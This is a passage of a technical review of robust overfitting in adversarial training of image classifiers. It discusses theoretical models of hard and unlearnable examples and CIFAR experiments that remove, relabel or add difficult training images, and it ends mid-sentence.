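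Lee and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training networks with perturbation budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 (out of 255). They measured the error norm for the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest images. The error norm is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It is 0 for a perfect prediction, 0.14 if a tenth of the probability goes to one wrong class, and 1.41 for a prediction that is certain and wrong. It roughly tracks the size of the loss gradient.

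After the learning rate dropped, the average error norm for easy images was small and similar at every budget, while for hard images it rose considerably with the budget. These comparisons are between different networks, whereas the theorem holds the classifier fixed. Comparing attacked and unaltered images within one network is a closer test. In the network trained at 8/255, the difference between the two was larger for hard images than for easy ones. That difference started to grow only after the learning rate dropped, when the network began to fit the hard images. Before then, their error norm was high even without an attack, as the case of a misclassified example would suggest.

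### Models trained only on hard examples

A large gradient doesn't by itself make a classifier worse on new inputs. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a model fits only hard examples. They averaged each example's loss under attack over all training epochs and ranked it against the rest of the training set, from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest).

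They found that the network design and the length of training barely affect this ranking. This is compatible with Lee and Chung's finding that larger networks learn many images that smaller ones cannot, because the order of difficulty can stay the same while larger networks learn more of the harder images.

When Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with PGD, the loss fell first on the easiest tenth of the images. Late in training, it fell fastest on the hardest groups, while robust test error rose. Robust overfitting did not occur when they trained on only the 10,000 easiest images, and it was more severe with only the 10,000 hardest than with a random 10,000.

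Their linear model is a logistic classifier with more input coordinates than training examples. An example with label y is r·y times a fixed unit vector, plus Gaussian noise of variance one in every coordinate. A small r makes an example hard, because its signal is weak compared with the noise. The attack adds a perturbation of limited Euclidean length.

Such an attack lowers every example's score by the same amount, ε times the length of the weight vector, so it doesn't change the max-margin direction. Liu and colleagues prove that adversarial training converges to that direction if some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under the attack. Standard training also converges to it, so the two methods produce the same classifier in this model.

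If all n training examples have strength r, the classifier's error on new inputs of strength s under an attack of size ε is

$$\Phi\big(\varepsilon - s\,g(r)\big), \qquad g(r)\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+d/n}}$$

where d is the number of coordinates. The quantity g measures how well the weight vector lines up with the signal. The expression for g is a simplification that treats the noise in different training examples as exactly perpendicular, which is nearly true when d is much larger than n.

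Take 100 training examples with 10,000 coordinates, and a test set made up equally of inputs with strengths 2 and 8. Training on examples of strength 8 gives g = 0.62 and a test error of 5% without an attack. Training on examples of strength 2 gives g = 0.20 and an error of 20%. An attack of size 1 raises these errors to 20% and 51%, so the difference between them doubles from 15 to 31 points. Liu and colleagues prove in general that the difference grows with the budget. (It can't do so forever, since a strong enough attack defeats both classifiers.)

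They conclude that adversarial training is more sensitive to the difficulty of its examples than standard training. In the linear model, however, the extra sensitivity comes entirely from the attack at test time, because standard training would have produced the same weights. The model can explain why hard examples make poor training data for a robust classifier, but not why adversarial training overfits when standard training does not.

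The theorem covers training sets with a single level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues do not treat mixtures, but the same calculation can be extended to them. With 100 examples of strength 8, g is 0.62. Adding 25 more of the same strength raises it to 0.67, but adding 25 of strength 2 instead lowers it to 0.57. With this many coordinates, the max-margin classifier gives every training example the same margin. The signal supplies less of that margin for a hard example, so the classifier makes up the difference by putting weight on that example's noise. Adding the hard examples lowers standard accuracy on new inputs of strength 2 from 89.4% to 87.4%, and robust accuracy against an attack of size 1 from 59.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on inputs of strength 8 hardly changes.

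### A bound on how steep the network must be

For nonlinear models, Liu and colleagues measure difficulty by label noise, σ², which is the variance of the label among inputs that look the same. They bound the network's Lipschitz constant, meaning the largest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. For a network with many more weights than inputs or training examples, the bound is approximately

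$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}, \qquad \gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C$$

Here b is the number of weights, c describes how concentrated the data are, and W and J limit the size of the weights and their effect on the output. C is the mean squared error on the attacked training set. The quantity h is the smallest amount by which an attacker can move the output up and down on any training example, and it never decreases as the budget grows.

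A network can fit noisy labels closely only by changing its output sharply between similar inputs. The bound therefore rises with the label noise and the budget. It also rises as C falls during training, which is consistent with robust overfitting starting late. Label noise reasonably describes some hard images, since the hardest ones Liu and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 include ambiguous and mislabelled photographs.

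The bound gives the direction of an effect and little idea of its size. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and 10,000 CIFAR images have 3,072 pixel values each, so nd/b is about 3, and the factor of 1/128 makes the bound tiny. A large Lipschitz constant also only permits vulnerability, since the steepest part of the function may be far from any real image. Liu and colleagues supplement the theorem with estimates for trained networks. The exact constant is infeasible to compute for a deep network, so these are upper bounds:

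| Training images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 59,100 | 60,600 | 145,400 |
| Random 10,000 | 289,800 | 799,600 | 936,300 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 724,200 | 1,176,000 | 5,672,400 |

The estimate for the hardest images is 12 times that for the easiest at the smallest budget and 39 times at the largest. Under Euclidean attacks the ratio is between 18 and 27. The trend agrees with the theorem but can't confirm it, because the estimates are upper bounds on the constant and the theorem gives a lower bound.

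### Memorising a ball around each training image

After robust overfitting, a network still labels more than 80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while its robust accuracy is around 50% or lower. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025), who also built the two-layer model with strong and weak patches, study how this combination arises. They look for classifiers whose standard test error and robust training error both go to zero as the input dimension grows, while their robust test error stays above some fixed level.

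Such a classifier is easy to construct. Start with an ordinary network f that labels unaltered inputs correctly but fails under attack. Then overrule it near the training examples:

$$f_S(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of training example } x_i\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This works if the two classes are more than 2ε apart, so that no input lies within ε of training examples from both. A training example altered by at most ε stays inside its ball and gets the correct label. A new image almost never falls inside a ball, so the original network classifies it. That network classifies unaltered images correctly but often gets attacked ones wrong.

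Li and Li prove that a network can closely approximate this classifier with roughly N × D more weights than the ordinary network needs, where N is the number of training examples and D is the input dimension. But for some data that meet the same assumptions, the number of weights any network needs for low robust test error grows exponentially with D. They suggest that adversarial training ends up memorising because memorising takes far fewer weights.

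The exponential result is a worst case, and there is no evidence that photographs reach it. Real networks evidently memorise with fewer parameters than even the smaller construction needs. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million, while a WRN-34-10 with about 46 million weights reached 99.57% robust training accuracy in Li and Li's experiments.

A more basic limitation is that the memorised balls have no effect on new images, so the classifier is exactly as robust on them as the network it started from. The construction explains how high standard accuracy can coexist with a large gap between robust accuracy on training and test data, which is what Li and Li mean by robust overfitting, but not why robust test accuracy falls during training.

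### Memorising noise when the attack nearly erases the signal

Li and Li's second model follows training over time. Each input consists of patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed unit vector multiplied by αy, and the others contain Gaussian noise at right angles to the signal. All examples are equally hard. The network has two layers, and each filter's response to a patch is raised to an odd power, such as three. The loss combines the unaltered and attacked versions of each example. The training attack may change only the signal patch, and only along the signal's direction.

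The budget is only slightly smaller than α, so the attack removes almost all of the signal. Suppose α is 10, the budget is 9.9 and a filter has a weight of 0.1 on the signal. The filter's cubed response is 1 for an unaltered example and one millionth for an attacked one.

Li and Li divide training into three phases. The signal weight first grows quickly, because every unaltered example contains the same signal. It stops growing at around 1/α, when the network has fitted the unaltered examples and the attacked ones contain too little signal to push it further. The attacked examples still have a high loss, and apart from the signal, only their noise distinguishes them. The network slowly learns the noise of each training example until it classifies all of them correctly under attack.

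The signal is enough to classify a new unaltered image correctly. If the new image is attacked, the attack removes almost all of the signal and the memorised noise is absent, so the prediction is close to random. Li and Li prove that the robust test error is at least about one half. A classifier that used only the signal would still be right every time, because the attack never quite reverses the signal.

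Their simulation ended with 100% standard and robust accuracy on the training set, but 98.5% standard and 17.5% robust accuracy on the test set. This result supports the theorem less than it appears to, because the signal strength and the attacker's budget were both set to 10. An attacker with that budget can erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have beaten chance under attack.

### A network that cannot use one of the robust features

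An attack budget that removes nearly all the signal poorly describes ordinary attacks on photographs. Lee and Chung reach a similar result with a signal much stronger than the attack. They assume instead that the network can't detect the signal in a few of the training examples.

Their inputs also have one signal patch and several patches of Gaussian noise. There are two robust features, u and v, at right angles to each other. The signal patch of a learnable example is αy·u and that of an unlearnable example is αy·v. The network adds up the cubed responses of its filters w to all patches x of the input:

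$$f(X)=\sum_{\text{filters}}\ \sum_{\text{patches}}\langle w,\,x\rangle^3$$

Lee and Chung keep every filter orthogonal to v throughout training, so the network's response to the signal patch of an unlearnable example is always zero. For the network, the example is equivalent to labelled noise. The example is unlearnable because of this constraint on the filters, and a network that could represent v would classify it robustly. This reflects the finding that larger networks have fewer unlearnable images.

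Their Theorem 4.7 concerns ordinary adversarial training with the logistic loss. With high probability the network learns u, and what happens next depends on the training set:

- If every training example is learnable, the network's responses to noise stay as small as they were before training, and robust test error goes to zero.
- If there are a few unlearnable examples, the network memorises the noise of at least one of them, and robust test error is at least about one half.

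The signal comes first because nearly all the examples share it and their gradients add up, whereas each noise patch occurs in only one example. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, memorising noise takes longer than learning the signal by a factor of

$$\frac{N\alpha^3}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of coordinates in a patch, and σ√d is the typical length of a noise patch. In Lee and Chung's simulations, with N = 200, α = 5, σ = 0.4 and d = 100, the factor is about 390.

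Once the network has learned u, the learnable examples have large margins and nearly stop contributing to training. An example with a margin of 6 has a gradient factor of 0.0025, compared with 0.5 for an unlearnable example whose margin is still zero. Further training therefore changes the network little unless the data include unlearnable examples. The gradients from those examples persist, and the network can reduce their loss only by responding to their noise.

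A rough calculation shows how an attacker can use what the network has memorised. Suppose a filter has learned a noise patch well enough that its response to the patch is 1. Its response to the fresh noise of a new image is random, with a typical size of 1/√d. In the simulations this is 0.1, or 0.001 after cubing, so standard accuracy hardly suffers. An attacker with a box budget of ε can shift each of a patch's d coordinates in the direction that increases the filter's response, and these small shifts add up to about 0.8ε/σ. With the simulated budget of 0.5, this is about 1, as strong as the response to the memorised patch itself. The attacker can do this in every noise patch at once and outweigh the signal without removing it.

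In the simulations, robust training accuracy reached 100%, but robust test accuracy collapsed as the share of unlearnable examples grew. The test sets also contained unlearnable examples, which this network can't classify, but they don't explain the collapse. Robust accuracy on such test sets stayed high when the network learned from a teacher with low confidence on the unlearnable examples.

### The limits of the theorem

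The theorem compares a training set with no unlearnable examples to one where their number lies between a constant and a small multiple of log d, where d is the number of coordinates. It doesn't cover gradual changes in the share of hard examples. Even with a million coordinates, log d is about 14, whereas ResNet-18 has thousands of unlearnable images in CIFAR-10. The proof also requires d to exceed the square of the number of training examples, which would mean billions of coordinates for CIFAR-10. The simulations use 200 examples and 100 coordinates, far outside this range, and still agree with the theorem, so the result probably doesn't depend on this requirement.

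The test distribution contains only learnable examples. Lee and Chung leave out hard examples because the network can't detect the feature that carries their label, so its robust error on them is high whatever it has learned. The theorem therefore concerns how hard training examples harm robust accuracy on typical inputs.

The restriction on the training attack is more serious. As in Li and Li's model, the training attack may change only the signal patch, while the test attack may change everything. Lee and Chung present this as an idealised setting, and argue that a failure even here must be intrinsic. But the restriction also makes memorising much easier. Their proof requires a budget larger than every noise value in the training set, so a training attack that could reach the noise patches could set them all to zero, leaving the network nothing to memorise. Li and Li's budget is also large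 enough to erase the noise.

PGD training on photographs attacks the whole image, and large networks still fit nearly all the attacked training images. Whatever they memorise must therefore survive the attack, unlike the noise in these two models.

### Shared and private memories

In the three-feature model, memorising means putting weight on one coordinate that all hard examples share and that is strong enough to withstand the training attack. In the patch models, it means learning the noise in individual examples. This noise is too weak to withstand an attack on it, but the training attack does not perturb it.

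In the three-feature model, giving each hard example its own coordinate almost eliminated the effect of hard examples on typical inputs. That calculation assumed that the attacker never alters empty coordinates. Suppose instead that the attacker can alter them at test time, and that the bias is zero. With m typical and n hard examples, each of the n private coordinates has 1/m of the robust weight, so altering all of them lowers the score by εn/m times the robust weight. A single shared coordinate has the same effect. With η = 2, ε = 1 and a hard share of 20%, robust accuracy on typical inputs is 77.3% in both cases, compared with 84.1% without hard examples. Private coordinates can therefore reduce robust accuracy as much as a shared one if the attacker can alter them at test time and training did not defend them.

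The models make these predictions about adding hard examples to the training set:

| Accuracy | Three-feature model, b = 0.5 | Linear model of Liu and colleagues, mixed example | Patch model of Lee and Chung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs, standard | falls slightly | falls slightly | hardly changes |
| Typical inputs, robust | falls | falls slightly | falls to about 50% or less |
| New hard inputs, standard | rises | falls | stays near 50% |
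| New hard inputs, robust | falls | falls | low throughout |

The entries for the linear model come from the extended calculation above, and the patch model's standard accuracies come from the rough calculation of filter responses. All three models predict lower robust accuracy on typical inputs. Their predictions differ for standard accuracy on new hard inputs, which rises only where hard examples share something a classifier can reuse.

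Lee and Chung ran a test on CIFAR-10 that helps to distinguish shared from private memories. They shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 on the full set with PGD. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images did serious harm. A coordinate shared by all hard examples could not fit the shuffled labels, since it would still indicate the original class. The network must therefore have memorised the unlearnable images one by one, and their correct labels apparently did little to improve its accuracy on new images.

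They also looked at test images that withstood a PGD attack when robust accuracy peaked but not at the end of training. These made up 10.21% of the test set under PGD training and 7.32% under TRADES, while 3.30% and 3.72% withstood the attack only at the end. Of the images that lost robustness, the final network still labelled more than 95% correctly when they were unaltered. One would expect this if the network keeps the signal it learned first and an attacker can now override it, but any process that moves these images closer to the decision boundary would produce the same result.

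The evidence suggests that memories are specific to single images and withstand an attack on the whole image. The three-feature model lacks the first property, and the patch models lack the second. Li and Li's classifier with a ball around each training example has both, but its memories don't harm its predictions on new images, so it can't explain the fall in robust test accuracy.

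## Experiments that change the share of hard examples

The obvious way to test these predictions is to add or remove hard images from a training set and retrain. Lee and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, a large image network, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong automated attack comparable to AutoAttack.

### Removing the hardest or the easiest images

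The network trained on all 50,000 images had a standard accuracy of 87.19% and a robust accuracy of 51.80%. Without the 10,000 hardest images, standard accuracy fell to 84.70% and robust accuracy rose to 53.36%. Without the 10,000 easiest, standard accuracy stayed about the same, at 87.27%, and robust accuracy fell to 49.71%.

The three-feature model can be put through the same experiment. Take the earlier example (η = 2, β = 0.25, ε = 1) with 40,000 typical and 10,000 hard training examples, and a test set that is 80% typical. Removing the hard examples lowers the hard share from 20% to zero, and removing 10,000 typical ones raises it to 25%. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, are:

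| | Hardest removed, standard | Hardest removed, robust | Easiest removed, standard | Easiest removed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | −2.5 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| Model as in the paper, b = 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Model with b = 0, empty coordinates open to attack at test time | −3.8 | +5.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of each change in both versions, except in one case where it predicts no change and the network's change was negligible. The sizes of the predicted changes mean little, because the example's parameters are not based on CIFAR-10.

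The result for easy images is also a weak test of the model, because removing any 10,000 training images usually makes a network less robust. The model omits this effect, since its accuracies depend only on the ratio of typical to hard examples. The result for hard images is more informative because robust accuracy rose despite the loss of data. But it rose by only 1.6 points, and with 10,000 test images the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point.

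Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images. They used both PGD training and TRADES, which makes eight comparisons. In all eight, standard accuracy fell while robust accuracy against the strong attack rose by between 0.03 points (STL-10 with PGD training) and 5.67 points (SVHN with PGD training).

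However, robust accuracy against an ordinary PGD attack fell in four of the eight comparisons, including both on CIFAR-10. The stronger attack is the better measure, so these drops don't cancel the gain, but one would expect a large improvement in robustness to show up under both attacks.

### How many images it helps to remove

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of hard images they removed, from none to 35% of the training set. Robust accuracy improved until they had removed about 20%, and then declined. It would not decline in the three-feature model, because once the hard examples are gone, removing typical ones doesn't change the ratio or the weights that depend on it. The decline suggests that a network still learns something robust from moderately hard images, and Lee and colleagues accept that real images may not divide into two types.

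In these runs the network trained on all the images until epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, and then continued without the hard ones. By then it had already learned whatever it could easily learn from them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of not fitting hard images at the end of training, which differs slightly from the effect of never training on them.

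The gain also depends on the perturbation budget. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, removing the hardest 10% of examples raised robust accuracy from 71.96% to 72.64% at a budget of 4/255, but lowered it from 83.04% to 82.70% at 2/255. With TRADES, removing them lowered robust accuracy at both budgets.

A count by Lee and Chung suggests why. They repeated their search for unlearnable images, the ones that all 60 of their robustly trained networks misclassify under attack, at five budgets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they found:

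| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable images | 38 | 642 | 2,518 | 5,217 | 7,865 |

At a budget of 2/255, almost no images are harmful, so removing 5,000 mostly discards useful data. The basic three-feature model cannot reproduce this, because whether an example is typical or hard in that model does not depend on the exact budget. Lee and colleagues reproduce it with an extended version that gives each example a robust coordinate with mean αηy, where α lies between 0 and 1 and varies between examples. An example is hard if αη is no larger than ε, so a larger budget makes more examples hard.

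The two sets of results do not fully agree. Lee and Chung found only 1,697 unlearnable images for the WRN-28-10 at 8/255, yet removing 10,000 images from the training set still helped a network of the same design. Either many images that some networks do learn are also harmful, or removing images also helps for some other reason.

### Hard images left out of training

The argument for a third kind of feature rests on the held-out test. A network resisted attacks on nearly all of the 5,000 hardest images if it had trained on them, and on almost none if it hadn't. Lee and colleagues ran the same test on the 5,000 easiest images, and a network that had never seen them still classified a large share correctly under attack.

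The three-feature model with no bias predicts the same contrast. Robust accuracy on hard examples drops from 84.1% to 30.9% when they are left out of training, while accuracy on typical examples stays the same when they are left out. The prediction again matches only the direction of the effect.

But half of this result is almost inevitable, because Lee and colleagues chose the hardest images by how often a network misclassified them. If the same images are difficult for every network, a network that never trains on them will misclassify them too. Different networks do seem to find the same images difficult. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and ranked all the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so they put about 92% of image pairs in the same order.

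Under attack, the WRN-28-10 misclassifies about 48% of new images. The hardest 5,000 images are only a tenth of the training set, so one would expect the model to fail on nearly all of them when they are held out. Held-out accuracy would therefore be close to zero even if difficulty varied smoothly, with no distinct group of hard images. By the same reasoning, the model would do well on the easiest tenth when they are held out.

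A better test would hold out images from every level of difficulty. Held-out accuracy should drop suddenly at some point in the difficulty ranking if there are two distinct types of example, and gradually if difficulty varies smoothly.

This problem does not affect the other half of the result. Choosing images because they were misclassified does not make a network more likely to fit them later, yet the network came to resist attacks on nearly all of them. It must have relied on something that training on the other 45,000 images does not provide. This is good evidence of memorisation, but not of a single coordinate that all hard images share.

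### Training on hard images alone

If hard images contain only non-robust and memorisation features, adversarial training on nothing else should fail, while standard training should still work. Lee and colleagues trained networks on just the 10,000 easiest or just the 10,000 hardest images and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Each cell for adversarial training gives standard accuracy first, then robust accuracy:

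| Training images | Standard training | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.46% | 75.66% / 62.00% | 69.65% / 51.51% | 61.63% / 39.56% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.60% | 45.47% / 22.54% | 32.17% / 9.04% | 19.92% / 8.68% |

In the three-feature model, a classifier trained only on hard examples puts all its weight on the memorisation coordinate. That coordinate is empty in typical inputs, so the classifier, which has no bias term, can only guess on them. It classifies 69.1% of new hard inputs correctly without an attack and 30.9% under attack. On a test set that is 80% typical, its standard accuracy is 53.8% and its robust accuracy is 46.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The network's standard accuracy of 19.92% and robust accuracy of 8.68% also fall on either side of the guessing rate, which is 10% with ten classes.

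The robust accuracy below 10%, which Lee and colleagues treat as a confirmation of the model, is weak evidence for it. An attacker who can change some of a classifier's predictions will push any poor classifier below chance, and a network with standard training falls to about zero. The comparison with standard training is much stronger evidence. With standard training, a network learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest, but with adversarial training at 8/255 it learned almost nothing from the hardest, as one would expect if the useful information in those images is mostly non-robust.

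Class imbalance cannot explain the failure by itself, because the easiest images are also spread very unevenly over the classes, and the network trained on them still reached 61.63%.

Adversarial training on hard images can still produce some robustness at smaller budgets. At 2/255 it gave a robust accuracy of 22.54%, more than twice the level of guessing, so even the hardest images have some robust features at that budget.

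### Random labels on hard images

Lee and colleagues also kept the 5,000 hardest images in the training set but gave them random labels. They compared this with the correct labels and with removing the images from the start. At the end of PGD training, the accuracies were:

| The 5,000 hardest images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
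| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Robust accuracy depended on whether the images were included, but hardly on whether their labels were correct. TRADES gave the same pattern, with robust accuracies of 46.69%, 46.15% and 48.78%. By contrast, randomly labelling the 5,000 easiest images made robust accuracy decline steadily during training.

Lee and colleagues say their model implies this, because random labels give the memorisation coordinate a wrong weight but not a zero one, but the model's equations do not support this. If the coordinate still indicates an image's true class, then in a two-class problem half of the random labels agree with it and half do not, so its average correlation with the labels is zero. Under attack, any weight on the coordinate then raises the loss, so training sets the weight to zero. Random labels should then have the same effect as removing the images, and robust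 accuracy should have risen to nearly 49%.

If the coordinate instead indicates whatever label the image received, training and all the accuracies are exactly the same as with correct labels. This matches the robust accuracies but not the 4.5-point fall in standard accuracy.

Memorisation of individual images explains the results better, as it did when Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images. A network can store any label for a single image, and storing a wrong one damages robustness about as much as storing the right one. Random labels lowered standard accuracy by 3.7 points more than removing the images did, so what a network learns from hard images must carry over to some unaltered test images. Otherwise, wrong labels would harm standard accuracy no more than right ones.

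### Adding atypical images to CIFAR-100

Earlier, Xu and colleagues had done the opposite and added difficult images. They started with the CIFAR-100 images that are typical by Feldman's memorisation score, and added none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. They trained networks with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and tested them on typical test images.

A ResNet-18 trained without atypical images classified 92% of the typical test images correctly, and 52% under attack. With all the atypical images added, these figures fell to 85% and 44%. This is stronger evidence than the removal experiments provide, because the network trained on more data did worse. It also avoids most of the selection problem, because Xu and colleagues chose the atypical images using memorisation scores from standard training, not by how hard they were for adversarially trained networks.

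The same effect appeared on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and it was clearest where atypical images were common. Atypical images make up about 40% of CIFAR-100 but just over 10% of CIFAR-10. With standard training, atypical images did no such harm, and on CIFAR-100 adding all of them slightly raised accuracy on typical images.

Xu and colleagues tested whether training on atypical images helps networks classify similar ones. They looked at test images whose correct classification under standard training depends heavily on a particular atypical training image. During adversarial training, standard accuracy on these test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at around 10% throughout, even though the networks learned to resist most attacks on the atypical training images. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, and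 the training set may contain only one or two images of a rare kind.

A comparison within a single training run gives all four accuracies in the central question. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the whole of CIFAR-100 and tested it twice, once when its robust accuracy peaked and once when its standard accuracy peaked. The second peak came near the end of training, after the network had fitted many more of the atypical images:

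| Point in training | Typical, standard | Typical, robust | Atypical, standard | Atypical, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak robust accuracy | 90.6% | 59.0% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| Peak standard accuracy | 88.3% | 51.0% | 40.1% | 8.3% |

The first three columns change as the theorems of Lee and colleagues imply. The last should fall but rises very slightly. The model gives a small rise from a very low level when it has no bias and the attacker can alter empty coordinates at test time.

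The model matches the size of the measured effects less well. In the example with b = 0.5, raising the hard share from zero to 50% lowers standard accuracy on typical inputs by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 2.6 points, while Xu and colleagues measured drops of 7 and 8 points. Other parameters would give other sizes. The near-equal drops in standard and robust accuracy are harder to explain. With no bias, the three-feature model predicts no change in standard accuracy, and the patch model of Lee and Chung predicts almost none.

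Xu and colleagues propose that some atypical images look like members of another class, and that learning them makes typical members of that class harder to recognise. For example, one plate in CIFAR-100 closely resembles an apple, and a network that learns to call it a plate will be worse at recognising ordinary apples. These models lack this mechanism. In the three-feature model, typical and hard examples use separate coordinates, so learning a hard example never changes the meaning of a feature that typical examples rely on.

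As a check, Xu and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of typical images from different classes. The measure they call cosine distance fell from 0.66 without atypical images to 0.59 with all of them, and they conclude that the classes had become more alike. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, so unless it is a misprint, the fall means that the classes had become less alike.

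### Replacing learnable images with unlearnable ones

Adding or removing images changes the size of the training set as well as the share of hard examples. Lee and Chung kept the size fixed by starting with CIFAR-10 images that all 60 of their networks classify correctly under attack, then replacing up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. When they used PGD training on a ResNet-18, robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images rose, and the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened.

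Every replacement also removes a learnable image, so some of the fall could come from having fewer good examples. A second comparison makes this unlikely. Lee and Chung trained other networks on the same images but replaced the usual labels with predictions from a teacher, a separate robust network. When the teacher's predictions for the unlearnable images had low confidence, robust test accuracy stayed stable even with 20% of these images in the training set. When the predictions had high confidence, accuracy fell much as it did with ordinary labels. Both groups of networks had lost the same learnable images, so that loss can't explain the difference. Training with the confident teacher pushed the network harder to fit the unlearnable images, although the two teachers also differ in other ways.

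The three-feature model predicts that robust accuracy falls for every type of input as the share of hard examples grows, but with b = 0.5 the predicted fall for typical inputs is tiny. The patch model of Lee and Chung predicts a severe fall even from a few unlearnable examples. The decline on CIFAR-10 is between these two predictions. It is clearly visible but grows gradually with the share of unlearnable images.

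### The classes of the removed images

The teacher comparison also deals with a problem in the removal experiments. Hard images are concentrated in a few classes, so removing the hardest ones changes how often each class appears in training. A network trained on fewer cats and dogs will predict "cat" and "dog" less often, and may then do better on the other classes, where robustness is easier to achieve. The PGD-trained network of Lee and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 67.62% on the five easier classes and 35.98% on the five harder ones.

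Lee and colleagues tested the role of class balance with TRADES on CIFAR-10. They removed 10% of the images, either the hardest overall or the hardest 500 in each class, and ranked difficulty in four ways. The baseline without removal had a robust accuracy of 54.08%:

| Measure of difficulty | Hardest overall | Hardest 500 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | 54.64% | 54.22% |
| Accumulated loss | 54.45% | 54.01% |
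| Error norm | 54.28% | 54.07% |
| Accuracy when left out of standard training | 54.25% | 53.97% |

With the paper's preferred measure, accumulated errors, balancing the classes reduced the gain by three quarters, from 0.56 to 0.14 points. With the other three measures, balanced removal left robust accuracy slightly below the baseline.

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that balanced selection is less effective. That is plausible, because removing 500 images from every class takes out fairly easy trucks and leaves some very hard cats, so fewer of the removed images are ones they consider harmful. But the result fits the other explanation equally well, that much of the gain comes from shifting the network away from difficult classes. Removing random images in the same class proportions as the hardest ones could separate the two explanations. If robust accuracy rose by a similar amount,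 the difficulty of the individual images would not be responsible.

All these differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Removing hard images under TRADES seems to help modestly, and the cause is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues' comparison may have the same weakness, because classes probably differ in how many atypical images they contain. A shift in class frequencies seems less likely to explain falls of 7 and 8 points, and it cannot explain the changes within a single training run, because the images stayed the same.

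### Why robust accuracy falls late in training

The timing of robust overfitting suggests that hard images may also contribute to it. In the training curves of Lee and colleagues, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, just as robust test accuracy began to fall. The rise and the fall were both larger at larger perturbation budgets. Accuracy on the easiest training images barely changed.

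Removing the 5,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 46.07% to 48.81%, still below the 51.80% that ordinary training reached at its best checkpoint in the first experiment. There are three main proposals for what else lowers robust accuracy by the end of training, and they are partly compatible.

Label noise is one source of hard examples. In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argued that a network which fits mislabelled examples becomes vulnerable to attack, even if its standard accuracy remains high. They found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR, and robustly trained networks failed to fit some of them. Their argument is mainly about why networks are vulnerable at all, but it extends easily to robust overfitting, since a network that starts fitting such images late in training would lose robustness at that point.

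Wrong labels cannot be the main cause, though they surely do some harm. The number of mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 is fixed, whereas the number of unlearnable images rises from 38 to 7,865 as the budget grows, and falls as networks get larger. The random-label experiment gives more direct evidence, because making most of the labels on the hardest images wrong lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Correcting the few that are already wrong would therefore probably achieve little.

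Dong and colleagues attribute the problem to how training uses the labels. A normal training label is one-hot, meaning it assigns a probability of 1 to the true class and 0 to all others. When an image lies near the boundary between classes, an attack can move it onto or across that boundary. A sensible prediction for the attacked image would be uncertain, but the one-hot label still assigns a probability of 1 to the original class. In this account, the label is correct for the photograph and becomes noisy only when training applies it to every alteration within the budget.

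Two observations support the explanation based on one-hot labels. Robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation budget was small, and the same images were hard for different networks, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the data. Both observations are also consistent with the hard images themselves being the cause. Lee and Chung's teacher experiment separates the two explanations because it kept the images and changed only the targets. The same images did little harm when the targets were uncertain, which favours the explanation based on one-hot labels.

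Dong and colleagues also tested how much a network can memorise under attack by giving every CIFAR-10 image a random label. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but PGD training did not learn the labels at all with any network design, optimizer or budget they tried. Both methods used the same networks, so a lack of capacity does not explain why PGD training failed.

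They trace the failure to unstable gradients. Let L be the loss on an unaltered input and J the loss on the worst alteration of it. If shifting the input by a distance s changes the gradient of L by at most Ks, then for any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂,

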